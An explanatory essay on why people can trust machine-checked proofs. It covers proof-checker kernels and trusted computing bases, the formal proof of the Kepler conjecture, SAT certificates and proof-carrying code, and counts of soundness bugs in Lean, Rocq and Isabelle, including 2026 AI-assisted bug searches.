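# Trust in machine-checked proofs: proof checkers, trusted computing bases and the certification of learned controllers

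## What does it take to trust a proof that a machine has checked?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument in which a computer program has checked every step against a fixed list of rules. Mathematicians use such proofs for theorems whose arguments are too long or intricate for human referees. Engineers use them to establish properties of software. For example, the CompCert project produced a C compiler with a proof of its correctness, and the seL4 project did the same for the core of an operating system. The first proof-checking programs date from the late 1960s.

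Most published proofs, by contrast, are written for experts and leave out the steps they can supply themselves. Writing out every step by hand is impractical. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* recounts that when Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to do so for only the most elementary parts of mathematics, they filled 2,500 pages, and Russell doubted that anyone would ever read them all. Computers can process proofs of this length, so including every step has become practical. But anyone who relies on the computer's answer has to trust the computer and much else.

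### Rules, proofs and checkers

A formal proof is a sequence of lines in a fixed logical language. Each line is an axiom or an assumption, or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule of inference. An axiom is a statement that the logical system accepts without proof. A rule of inference permits a new line whenever earlier lines have a certain shape.

Here is a small one. Assumption A is "the valve is open and the pump is running". Assumption B is "if the pump is running, then the tank is filling". The proof has three lines:

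1. The pump is running. (From A. Rule: from "X and Y", write Y.)
2. The tank is filling. (From B and line 1. Rule: from "if X then Y" together with X, write Y.)
3. The pump is running and the tank is filling. (From lines 1 and 2. Rule: from X and Y separately, write "X and Y".)

Logicians call the rules conjunction elimination, modus ponens and conjunction introduction. Line 2 passes the check if the part of B between "if" and "then" matches line 1 word for word and the part after "then" matches line 2. The check doesn't require knowing what a pump is. If someone instead inferred "the pump is running" from B and "the tank is filling", the check would fail because no rule on the list has that form. It should fail, since rain might be filling the tank.

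Finding a proof is harder than checking one. If ten moves are possible at every line, a twenty-line proof is one of 10²⁰ paths, while checking it takes twenty comparisons. The search is harder still in realistic logics, because the prover may introduce any auxiliary statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether a proof exists.

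Checking a proof is mechanical, but it can take a lot of computation. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values grow so fast that no computer could write out ack(100). Checking that ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by calculating both terms would never finish, but the check is trivial if the proof shows that n − n = 0 for every n and applies that to ack(100).

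People seldom write formal proofs line by line. They work in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, where they type high-level commands and let programs called tactics search for the missing lines. They usually save a script from which the software reconstructs the formal proof. Tactics can be large and full of bugs without making the proof less trustworthy, because their output goes to the kernel, the only part of the assistant that decides whether a proof is accepted. Designers therefore keep the kernel small. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, this design gives users a rich working environment and still lets them extract the finished proof in a form that others can verify without trusting that environment. A proof checker is a program that only accepts or rejects finished formal proofs, whether or not it is part of an assistant.

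A checker is sound if whatever it accepts really follows from the axioms and assumptions. A soundness bug is an error that lets it accept something false. Sound checking does not help if the axioms contradict one another, since every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean therefore tracks the axioms behind each proof so that people can audit them, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold: the kernel, the compiler that translated it, the hardware underneath and the axioms. Pollack adds the software that displays formulas. A person reads text on a screen, but the kernel works on an internal data structure, so if the software displayed a different formula from the one the kernel checked, the reader could be misled about what was proved even if the kernel had no bugs.

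### From the existence of a proof to reliance on it

The sentence "a computer has verified this theorem" can cover six different claims:

1. A proof exists.
2. Someone has written it down.
3. A checker accepted it.
4. The person relying on the result has reason to believe that a sound checker accepted it.
5. The theorem means what people intended it to mean.
6. The theorem describes the system that will run.

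Any of these can hold while the next one fails. Pierre de Fermat stated his "last theorem" in 1637, and a proof already existed in the logician's sense, but nobody could produce one for more than 350 years. A written argument may also fail to be a proof. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* reports that Andrew Wiles presented his argument for Fermat's theorem in 1993 to applause and headlines, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took him another year to repair.

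Before a checker can process a paper proof, even a correct one, someone must translate it into the checker's formal language and fill in each step that the author thought obvious. This can take years.

A checker accepts a proof on one machine, and most people only hear about it through a report, which can be true and still mislead them. Lean's editor shows a double blue check mark beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the user has to ask for the list of axioms to notice this. Bugs in the checker or the compiler, and deliberate fraud, are further risks.

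Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis thought this difficulty was fatal. They argued in 1979 that people come to believe a mathematical proof gradually, as colleagues read, discuss and reuse it, but that they must accept a machine-checked proof on blind faith or not at all. Pollack agrees that proofs earn belief gradually but argues that machine-checked proofs can earn it too. A sceptic can read a simple checker, which is far shorter than the proofs it processes, and then run it personally. Others can do the same with their own checkers, so the community also scrutinises machine-checked proofs, though indirectly. Running one checker on several unrelated computers makes it implausible that a compiler or hardware fault explains the result. It doesn't reveal a mistake in the checker's own code, which every computer will repeat; guarding against that requires a second checker, written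 separately. Pollack concedes that belief in a machine's answer depends on physics, because the chip must behave as its designers predict, whereas belief in a proof read by eye does not depend on a scientific theory in the same way. This difference matters for the philosophy of mathematics, but in practice reading a long proof oneself is less reliable than checking it by machine.

All of this concerns the question "is it a theorem?", which a machine can answer. Pollack leaves the question "what theorem is it?" to people, because answering it means comparing the formal statement with an informal idea. This takes little work, since the reader needs only the formal statement, any outstanding assumptions and the definitions the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, and none of the lemmas used in the proof. For Fermat's theorem that is very little text. *Asking the Right Question* (2026)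 is hopeful for this reason, arguing that people could leave hundreds of pages of reasoning to the kernel and compare only two short statements. The same essay calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all, which seems right, because the check gives the error authority.

A theorem can mean exactly what its author intended and still not describe the real system. If the pipe between the pump and the tank has burst, assumption B is false, and the tank stays empty even though the three-line proof above is still valid. Similarly, a proof about a program's source code covers the running program only if the compiler translated the code correctly. According to Pollack, proofs about hardware and software always refer to some model of the physical world, and no model is complete. Proofs in pure mathematics don't depend on such a model, which makes them useful for studying the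 other difficulties in trusting a checked proof.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed a proof around 1990, but Thomas Hales published counterexamples to it, and a bitter dispute followed. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998.

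Their argument shows that any denser packing would contain a ball whose neighbours form a pattern of a restricted kind. One computer program listed the more than 5,000 possible patterns. A second used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to show that none of them could occur in space. A third established the many inequalities that the rest of the argument relies on. The code and data took up over 3 gigabytes.

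The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof of the Kepler conjecture. According to MathWorld, they worked for more than four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Cambridge University Press reports that they found no errors in what they checked but lacked the time and energy to check everything. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they "became exhausted and quit". The 99% was the referees' own judgment rather than a calculated probability, and it did not indicate where an error might lie. Press reports in 2003 had led readers to expect an editorial note about the unchecked parts, but the *Annals* printed the paper in 2005 without one. The full proof appeared in 2006.

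By then Hales had decided to go round the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the conjecture, and groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in August 2014. It took an estimated 20 work years and about half a million lines of proof script. Most of it is in HOL Light, a proof assistant with ten rules of inference, three axioms and a kernel of a few hundred lines. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give the statement that the kernel accepted. Take balls of radius 1 and let V be the set of their centres, so that any two points of V lie at least 2 apart. Then for every such V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

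πr³/√18 + cr²

points of V. A ball of radius 1 has 1/r³ of the volume of that sphere, so dividing by r³ turns the count into a density: at most π/√18 + c/r. As the sphere grows, c/r shrinks to nothing and Kepler's bound remains. The choice of definitions matters here. Had someone typed 3 in place of 2 as the minimum distance, the theorem would have covered only looser arrangements, and the kernel would have accepted the proof all the same.

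Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours, because HOL Light derives each arithmetic result by logical rules instead of using the processor's floating-point arithmetic. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

Flyspeck verified a rewritten version of Hales's 1998 proof, not the original. The new version uses a simpler way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original text or its code. The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error was in the original proof's central estimate, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) fixed it. The team also found a bug in the program that listed the patterns. It had not affected the 1998 result, but it had caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two cases. So the referees were right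 about the theorem, and their unease about the details was justified.

The formal proof has its own weak points. The team verified the list of patterns in Isabelle, and then a person translated the resulting statement by hand into HOL Light, which takes it as an assumption. Hales calls this "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Mark Adams later replayed the main part of the proof in a separate program, HOL Zero. This is good evidence against a kernel bug, but it doesn't test the translation, because the replayed theorem also assumes the pattern list. The Isabelle part also enlarges the trusted computing base, because Isabelle converts the enumeration into ordinary program code, runs it and accepts the outcome as a theorem. Still, an auditor can compare the two versions of the statement, whereas nobody could investigate the referees' remaining 1% of doubt. The need for such audits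 has grown as proofs have become longer. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 runs to roughly 17 million lines.

### Learned controllers and safety cases

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that is trained on data to choose the actions of a physical system such as an aircraft or a car. Its developers may run a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network's outputs satisfy some property for every input in a given set. They may then cite the result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The safety case relies on the verifier's answer, as trust in the proof of Kepler's conjecture relied on the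 kernel's acceptance, and the same gaps between the six claims remain. The property may hold although no verifier manages to prove it. A soundness bug may let the verifier "prove" something false, and a regulator may have to trust the developer about which program ran on which file. The property may omit the situation that causes the crash. Unlike a theorem about balls in Euclidean space, a theorem about a controller is meant to describe a physical system. It concerns a mathematical model of the network, the vehicle and their surroundings, whereas the passengers' safety depends on the actual chip, sensors and weather.

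## How is a proof checker built so that little of it has to be trusted?

HOL Light, the proof assistant used for most of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, has a kernel of about 500 lines of code in one file, and the rest of the program is many times larger. Proof assistants keep the code outside the kernel from producing false theorems in two main ways. One goes back to Automath, a system that Nicolaas de Bruijn began in Eindhoven in the late 1960s, and the other to Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and his colleagues announced in 1975.

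### Storing the whole proof

In de Bruijn's design, the proof assistant writes the complete formal proof as data, called a proof object, and a separate program checks it. Most such assistants write the proof object as an expression in a typed programming language. In an ordinary language, a type is a label such as "number" or "text". In these assistants' languages, every statement is also a type, and an expression has that type if it proves the statement.

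The three-line proof about the tank becomes a single expression. Let a be a proof of assumption A, "the valve is open and the pump is running". Let b be a proof of assumption B, "if the pump is running, then the tank is filling". A proof of "if X then Y" is a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y. The proof object is

pair(second(a), b(second(a)))

and the checker works through it from the inside out. Since a proves an "and" statement, second(a) proves the second half of it, "the pump is running". The function b accepts a proof of that statement and returns a proof of "the tank is filling". The outer pair joins the two results with "and". The checker has now computed which statement the expression proves, and it compares this with the theorem that the user claimed. If someone had given b a proof of "the valve is open" instead, the checker would have reported a type error, much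 as a compiler does when a program multiplies a number by a word.

This check does not use the user's script or the tactics. An assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs, a definition that Lawrence Paulson (2022) takes from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. The program can be small even when the proof runs to many megabytes, because the logic has few rules. Someone who distrusts the assistant completely can write their own checker, but they then have to trust that checker, the compiler and hardware it depends on, the logic with its axioms, and their own reading of the theorem.

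The main drawback of proof objects is their size. Milner's first system, Stanford LCF, ran in 1972 on a computer that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than 1 MB of memory. Proof objects quickly filled the memory.

### Keeping only the theorems

Milner's solution was to carry out the steps of a proof without recording them. Edinburgh LCF keeps the theorems and discards the rest, which Paulson's source for the history, Mike Gordon, compares to a lecturer wiping a small blackboard to make room for the next part of a proof. The system needs some other way to guarantee that every theorem has a proof, and Milner found it in the programming language. He made "theorem" an abstract data type, a type whose values only a fixed set of functions can construct. Those functions are the kernel, and each one implements an axiom or a rule of inference. In this design the proof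 about the tank is a short program:

1. t1 = second(assume(A)). The result is the theorem "the pump is running", given A.
2. t2 = modus_ponens(assume(B), t1). The result is "the tank is filling", given A and B.
3. t3 = both(t1, t2). The result is "the pump is running and the tank is filling", given A and B.

The function modus_ponens compares the part of B between "if" and "then" with t1 and stops with an error if they differ. A tactic may be thousands of lines long and may call these functions in any order, but it has no other way to make a theorem. If its author tries to construct one directly, the language's type checker rejects the tactic before it runs. Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) quotes the original Edinburgh LCF text as saying that this security "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs". Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light follow the LCF architecture.

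The trusted computing base here includes the kernel functions and also the language's compiler and runtime, because the language stops other code from forging a theorem. According to Ken Kubota, the long-standing Isabelle developer Makarius Wenzel argues that HOL Light has a provably safe kernel but runs it in OCaml, an unsafe language. OCaml has functions that bypass its type checks, so the 500 lines are only part of what a user of HOL Light trusts. A sceptic can also recheck only the script, and running it requires the same assistant. Wenzel has asked for a separately written and maintained checker for HOL, the logic that these systems share, preferably not written in C++ or OCaml.

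Naskrecki's course notes, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, point out that neither design is automatically sound. A mistake in a rule can make either one unsound. Proof objects give people a chance to find such a mistake from outside the checker. People can store them, replay them in another program, or damage them on purpose to test whether a checker rejects them. An LCF kernel can allow some of these checks if its developers make it log each rule it applies. Such logs make it possible to replay a HOL Light proof in a different HOL system.

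### What Lean's kernel does

Lean follows de Bruijn's design. A large program called the elaborator translates what the user typed into proof objects in a minimal language, and the kernel checks those objects. The kernel does considerably more than the tank example suggests.

The kernel's basic operation is type checking. It computes the type of an expression and compares it with the claimed statement. This is harder than matching text because Lean's logic counts two expressions as the same if computation turns one into the other, which logicians call definitional equality. For example, the usual Lean proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is "rfl", which proves only statements of the form t = t, so the kernel has to establish that both sides are the same. The definition of addition has two cases, n + 0 = n and n + succ(m) = succ(n + m), where succ(m) is the number after m. Applying the second case twice and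 then the first turns 2 + 2 into succ(succ(2)), which is 4. To decide such questions in general, the kernel contains an interpreter that unfolds definitions and runs functions.

Broekhoff (2025) lists other features that complicate the comparison. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called definitional proof irrelevance. It also sorts types into numbered levels, or universes, to block paradoxes like Russell's, which involves the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. A single definition can work at every level, so the kernel has to compare formulas for levels as well as ordinary expressions.

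The kernel also processes inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to construct their elements. The natural numbers have two constructors, zero and succ. From such a declaration the kernel generates a recursor, a rule that covers both definition by recursion and proof by induction. For the natural numbers, the recursor takes a result for zero and a way to get from the result for n to the result for n + 1, and returns a result for every number. The kernel must also check that the constructors fit the type's specification, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains.

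Some type declarations would make the logic inconsistent. Suppose Lean allowed a type Bad with one constructor, mk, which takes a function from Bad to False (the statement that has no proof) and returns an element of Bad. Define a function g on Bad by g(mk(f)) = f(mk(f)). Since g is a function from Bad to False, mk(g) is an element of Bad. Then g(mk(g)) is a proof of False, from which every statement follows. The kernel therefore rejects any constructor that takes a function whose input is the type being defined.

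The kernel also accepts nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. It creates an auxiliary copy of the list type, treats the trees and the copied lists as a joint definition, and then translates the result back.

The last part is arithmetic. Written with succ, the number one million is a million symbols long, and multiplying two such numbers step by step would be far too slow. The kernel therefore stores numbers in binary and uses fast built-in code for fifteen operations, including addition, multiplication, powers and greatest common divisors. This lets it confirm by "rfl" that 10¹⁵ × 2·10¹⁸ = 2·10³³. For large numbers it calls GMP, a widely used arithmetic library written in C. GMP is therefore part of the kernel's trusted code, according to the *Natural numbers* chapter of Lean's official documentation.

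All this takes several thousand lines of C++, not counting GMP. The exact total depends on which code one includes. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) told other Lean users that he had said for years that Lean had a small core, but when people started asking how many lines it had, he realized he didn't know.

### Does so much belong in the kernel?

Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. The first of his two arguments, made in April in *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson, 2026), is that Lean does not need proof objects. He imagines a division operator that takes three arguments: x, y and a proof that y is not zero. Nobody wants the value of x/y to depend on which proof was supplied, so a logic of this kind needs proof irrelevance, which treats all proofs of a statement as equal. Lean has proof irrelevance, so nothing later can depend on the details of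 any one proof. Paulson thinks Lean keeps these massive proof objects for no reason, since Milner showed that an abstract data type makes them unnecessary.

Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple arithmetical procedure, and both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traced the error to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he objects to Lean's developers putting the faulty code inside the kernel.

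*Inductive datatypes in HOL* (Berghofer and Wenzel, 1999) describes three ways for a system to support inductive types. It can assume the properties of each new type as axioms, which risks a contradiction. It can build inductive types into the logic, as Rocq does and as Lean later did. Or it can define each new type in terms of existing types and prove the induction and recursion rules as theorems. Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light take the third approach. When a user declares a type of trees, a program outside the kernel picks out a suitable subset of an existing type and proves, using the kernel's ordinary rules, that this subset behaves as trees should. If the program has a bug, the proof fails and the user gets an error message. A similar bug in Lean's kernel can yield a false theorem, because nothing checks the recursor that the kernel generates.

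The usual defence of a more capable kernel is performance, since a kernel without built-in arithmetic can be as slow as HOL Light was on the Kepler inequalities. Andrej Bauer defended such a kernel on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2016). He wrote that logicians of the last century asked what people could prove formally in principle, and that the task now is to prove things formally in practice. He wanted checkers that remain trusted but let users express their mathematics directly, including their computations, instead of reducing everything to a traditional derivation. In Lean, which is based on type theory, users also expect a recursive function to compute by definitional equality, but a function derived from a low-level encoding may do so very slowly or not at all.

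This is a good argument for fast arithmetic and for an interpreter, but a weaker one for nested types, where the Collatz bug was. Lean 3 translated these types outside the kernel, so the logic does not require the kernel to handle them, although the translated definitions were less convenient to compute with.

Lean's defenders also point out that anyone can export a Lean proof to a file and check it with a program by a different author, which Isabelle's users cannot do as easily. The files are large but now manageable. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the export of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, is 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines long, and the fastest independent checker checks it in 63 seconds with 5 GB of memory. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that the checker Nanoda needed 28 minutes on 80 processor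 threads for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean also doesn't have to keep every proof in expanded form, because later proofs refer to a theorem by name once the kernel has accepted it. Paulson's point about memory is therefore much weaker for Lean, though he still finds it easy to run out of memory on large developments.

The two sides' arguments interact. An independent checker for Lean has to reimplement definitional equality, universe levels and nested types, and the more it reimplements, the likelier it is that two programmers make a mistake in the same place. Nanoda's acceptance of the Collatz "disproof" is a counterexample to the common view, stated in Hindustan Times, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Paulson seems right that a checker's logic should be as small as its users can tolerate. That is a reason to move nested types out of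 the kernel, but not a reason for Lean to stop storing proofs.

### Solvers that output certificates

Proof assistants are not the only programs whose answers people want to check. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and decides whether any assignment meets all of them. Each condition is a clause, a set of alternatives of which at least one has to hold. Here are four clauses about x and y, where ¬ means "not":

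1. x or y
2. x or ¬y
3. ¬x or y
4. ¬x or ¬y

A solver can show that a set of clauses is satisfiable by printing a satisfying assignment, which a few lines of code can check. This two-variable set is unsatisfiable, since each of the four possible assignments violates one clause. Checking every assignment is easy here, but a thousand variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, so a proof of unsatisfiability has to be shorter than a list of them all. The solver therefore produces a certificate, which records the clauses it derived along the way.

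For the four clauses above, the certificate lists the clause "x" and then the empty clause. The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it, and deriving it proves that the original set is unsatisfiable. To check "x", the checker assumes ¬x and looks for clauses with only one alternative left, which must then be true. This process is called unit propagation. Clause 1 now requires y, but clause 2 requires ¬y. This is a contradiction, so x must hold, and the checker adds it to the list as clause 5. Next it checks the empty clause, which needs no assumption. Clause 5 gives x, so clause 3 requires y and clause 4 requires ¬y. This contradiction follows from the clauses alone, so the checker accepts the certificate.

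In the standard DRAT format, with 1 standing for x and a 0 marking the end of each line, the whole certificate is

```
1 0
0
```

The checker has to find the relevant clauses for itself, which is slow when there are millions. A later format, LRAT, numbers each new clause and lists the clauses to use, in order:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, "x", and lists clauses 1 and 2 for the checker to use. The second adds clause 6, which is empty, and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4. The file is larger, but the checker no longer has to search for the clauses it needs, so its code can be much simpler.

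Both formats also allow steps that delete clauses the solver no longer needs, which saves memory and time. Another kind of step adds a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones but cannot make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable, so if the enlarged set is contradictory, the original was too. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable z as an abbreviation for "x and y". The clause "¬z or x" does not follow from anything about x and y, but it is harmless because z appears nowhere else and can always be false. To verify that such a clause is harmless, the checker applies a mechanical test to all the clauses that contain the opposite of one chosen alternative in it. Here the chosen alternative is ¬z and its opposite is z.

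Certificates can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to prove that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours gives all three members of some Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) the same colour. Their certificate took up almost 200 terabytes. We don't have to trust the solver or its heuristics, but we still have to trust the checker and the program that turned the mathematical question into clauses. If that program had added an extra condition, the clauses might have been unsatisfiable only because of that condition, and the certificate would still have been valid.

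### Solvers without certificates

An SMT solver extends a SAT solver to statements about numbers, arrays and other data. It can show, for example, that x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1 cannot all be true. A certificate for that answer might be an instruction to add the first two inequalities, which gives x + y ≥ 2 and contradicts the third. Other kinds of reasoning are harder to record. An SMT solver simplifies its input heavily before the search and combines several specialised procedures, and each of these needs its own format and checking code.

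Many tools therefore accept the solver's answer without checking it. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, translates the question of whether a program can violate its specification into formulas. It normally passes these to Z3, an SMT solver that de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner developed at Microsoft before de Moura turned to Lean. If Z3 answers "unsatisfiable", Dafny reports that the program is correct. The trusted computing base then includes Dafny's translation and all of Z3, which is hundreds of thousands of lines of C++. Isabelle can also call Z3, but it uses the answer as a guide and rebuilds the argument with its own kernel. If Z3's answer is wrong, the reconstruction fails and the user loses some time. Z3 can print proofs to help with the reconstruction, though some of their steps are so coarse that Isabelle has to search for the missing detail.

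Trusting a solver's answer without checking a proof is reasonable when looking for bugs, since missing one does little harm, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a system is safe. Users of neural network verifiers face the same choice, though only some of these verifiers output certificates that can be checked.

Lean offers a similar shortcut. Its native_decide command compiles a decision procedure to machine code, runs it and accepts the result as an axiom, which appears when the user asks for the list of axioms. This is much faster than the kernel's interpreter, but it adds the compiler and every optimised library function to the trusted computing base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where compiled code disagrees with Lean's logical definition. If a program asks for a one-byte slice at a position extremely far past the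 end of a string, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returns the entire original string. That contradiction is enough for a very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem, although the kernel has no bug.

### Proof-carrying code

In the late 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same division of labour to software from strangers. Suppose that a computer receives a program over a network and wants to run it at full speed, without letting it read or overwrite other programs' memory. With proof-carrying code, this works as follows:

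1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example a range of memory addresses that the program may use.
2. The sender compiles the program and produces a formal proof that the machine code obeys the policy.
3. The sender transmits the code and the proof together.
4. The recipient works out from the code which statement needs a proof, checks the sender's proof of that statement, and runs the program if the check succeeds.

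The recipient doesn't need to know who sent the code. If an attacker alters the code on the way, the proof will normally no longer match it, and if the proof still matches, the altered code is also safe.

In Necula's version, a large trusted program with the rules of a particular programming language built in does the first half of step 4. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to find out how small the trusted part could be. Theirs has fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with the 36,000 they cite for SpecialJ, a Java system based on proof-carrying code, and the 50,000 to 200,000 they cite for various Java virtual machines, the programs that ordinarily run Java code.

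They achieved this by defining safety in terms of the processor alone. A state of the machine consists of the contents r of its registers and the contents m of its memory. For each instruction, a formula gives the next state. For example, after the instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the sum in register 1, register 1 holds r(2) + r(3), and the other registers and the memory are unchanged. An illegal instruction, or an access to a forbidden address, has no next state. A state is safe if every state that the machine can reach from it has a next state. A program p is safe if starting it at its first instruction gives a safe state, wherever it sits in memory and whatever else the registers and memory contain. Appel and colleagues described only part of the instruction set of the Sparc, the processor they used. This omission is cautious because the checker treats any instruction without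 a description as illegal.

The recipient has to supply the logic and the statement of the theorem, and the sender supplies only the proof. Otherwise an attacker could add a rule that proves everything, or prove something irrelevant. Every definition that the statement depends on is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Appel and colleagues count them as follows:

| Part of the safety specification | Lines |
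|---|---|
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| How numbers encode Sparc instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Total | 1,865 |

This leaves at most about 830 lines for the checker, a C program that checks proofs and then loads and runs the code. Appel and colleagues kept it this short by accepting longer proofs. They developed their proofs in Twelf, which lets users omit details and then reconstructs them, but the reconstruction algorithm is too complicated for a minimal checker. Writing out every detail can make a proof exponentially longer, so they used fully explicit proofs in which repeated parts appear only once. With this format, the checker doesn't have to fill in missing details or parse text. Necula left more for the checker to fill in, which makes the proofs shorter but the checker more complex.

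Appel and colleagues admit that line counts are a crude measure. They cite an estimate that early web browsers with Java had one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate SpecialJ would contain about twelve such bugs and the minimal system about one, which is not reassuring by itself. The stronger argument for the small system is that a person can read all of it. The checker uses no libraries and is short enough for an auditor to inspect even its compiled machine code. Most of the reading, however, is in the specification, where an auditor has to check the thousand lines that define the processor's instructions against its manual. If the formula for the load instruction omitted the condition on addresses, a program could read forbidden memory and still have a valid proof of safety.

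## How often have proof checkers accepted false proofs?

Appel and colleagues had to take their estimate of bugs per line from web browsers, but proof assistants now have their own bug records. Until 2026, these records suggested that people find a soundness bug in a major proof assistant between once a year and once a decade. Then people began using AI models to search for such bugs, and Lean's developers fixed at least seven in one summer.

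Whoever finds a soundness bug usually demonstrates it with a proof of False. Every statement follows from False, so the same bug can be used to "prove" Fermat's theorem or "disprove" any conjecture.

### What the counts cover

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, which records the affected versions, who found each bug and, for many entries, how likely users are to hit it by accident. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) puts the average at about one critical bug a year. The list includes errors in two fast evaluators that many proofs never use. One evaluator confused certain constructors of a type if the type had more than 256 of them.

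For Isabelle, Paulson counts about one soundness bug in ten years. This is his own estimate, not a tally from a maintained list. He includes a 2025 error in normalisation by evaluation, a feature that proves theorems by running program code. This feature is outside Isabelle's kernel, so a strict count of kernel bugs would omit the error.

Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history, according to *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro's account of a Lean checker written in Lean. In Lean 4, Carneiro's attempt to verify parts of his checker exposed one soundness bug, as the first version of *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel, five of which fix soundness errors. The notes also state whether each error affected users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers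 recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

| Fix | What the kernel failed to handle correctly | Affected comparator users? |
|---|---|---|
| 14498 | Leftover temporary variables in definitions that it never unfolds | No |
| 14577 | Wrongly typed arguments inside nested inductive types | Yes |
| 14609 | Part of the module system | No |
| 14613 | Universe levels that may simplify to the level of statements | Yes |
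| 14616 | User-chosen names that clash with its internal names for nested types | No |

A sixth change closes a possible soundness hole. The other six are precautions or have no known effect on soundness.

These figures cannot be used to rank the three systems, because they count different things. Paulson includes an error outside the kernel, while Lean's notes list individual repairs, two of which concern nested types. Even within one system, people have to decide what to count. After the fix for wrongly typed arguments, a Lean contributor pointed out a similar declaration that the new check still accepted. Nobody knew how to derive False from it, so Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* lets a checker accept or reject it and leaves it out of the soundness results. Lean's developers later made the kernel reject such declarations, according to the Lean Language Reference's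 *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026). Whether this counts as another bug depends on how strict the definition is.

The more serious problem is that all of these counts include only bugs that people have found. A proof assistant can have many soundness bugs but a short list of known ones if few people look for them.

### Stérin's search

In 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to look for soundness bugs in Rocq, Lean's official kernel and Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Soundness bugs suit this kind of search because no human has to judge whether it succeeded. A model can propose thousands of strange files, and a file matters only if the checker accepts a proof of False in it.

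Stérin's search found seven ways to prove False in Rocq, two bugs in Nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. At Rocq's historical rate, seven bugs would have taken about seven years to find. The comparison is rough, since two ways to prove False may share a cause and would then be one entry on Rocq's list. Still, it suggests that the old rate depended heavily on how hard people had been looking for bugs.

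In March 2026 de Moura gave a reason to trust Lean despite such bugs. He claimed that at least one independent kernel had caught each soundness bug found in Lean up to then, by rejecting a false proof that the official kernel accepted. Four months later a single file tested this safeguard.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no "sorry", and both Lean and a week-old copy of Nanoda accepted it.

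On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. According to de Moura, Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. A corrected release came out the same day.

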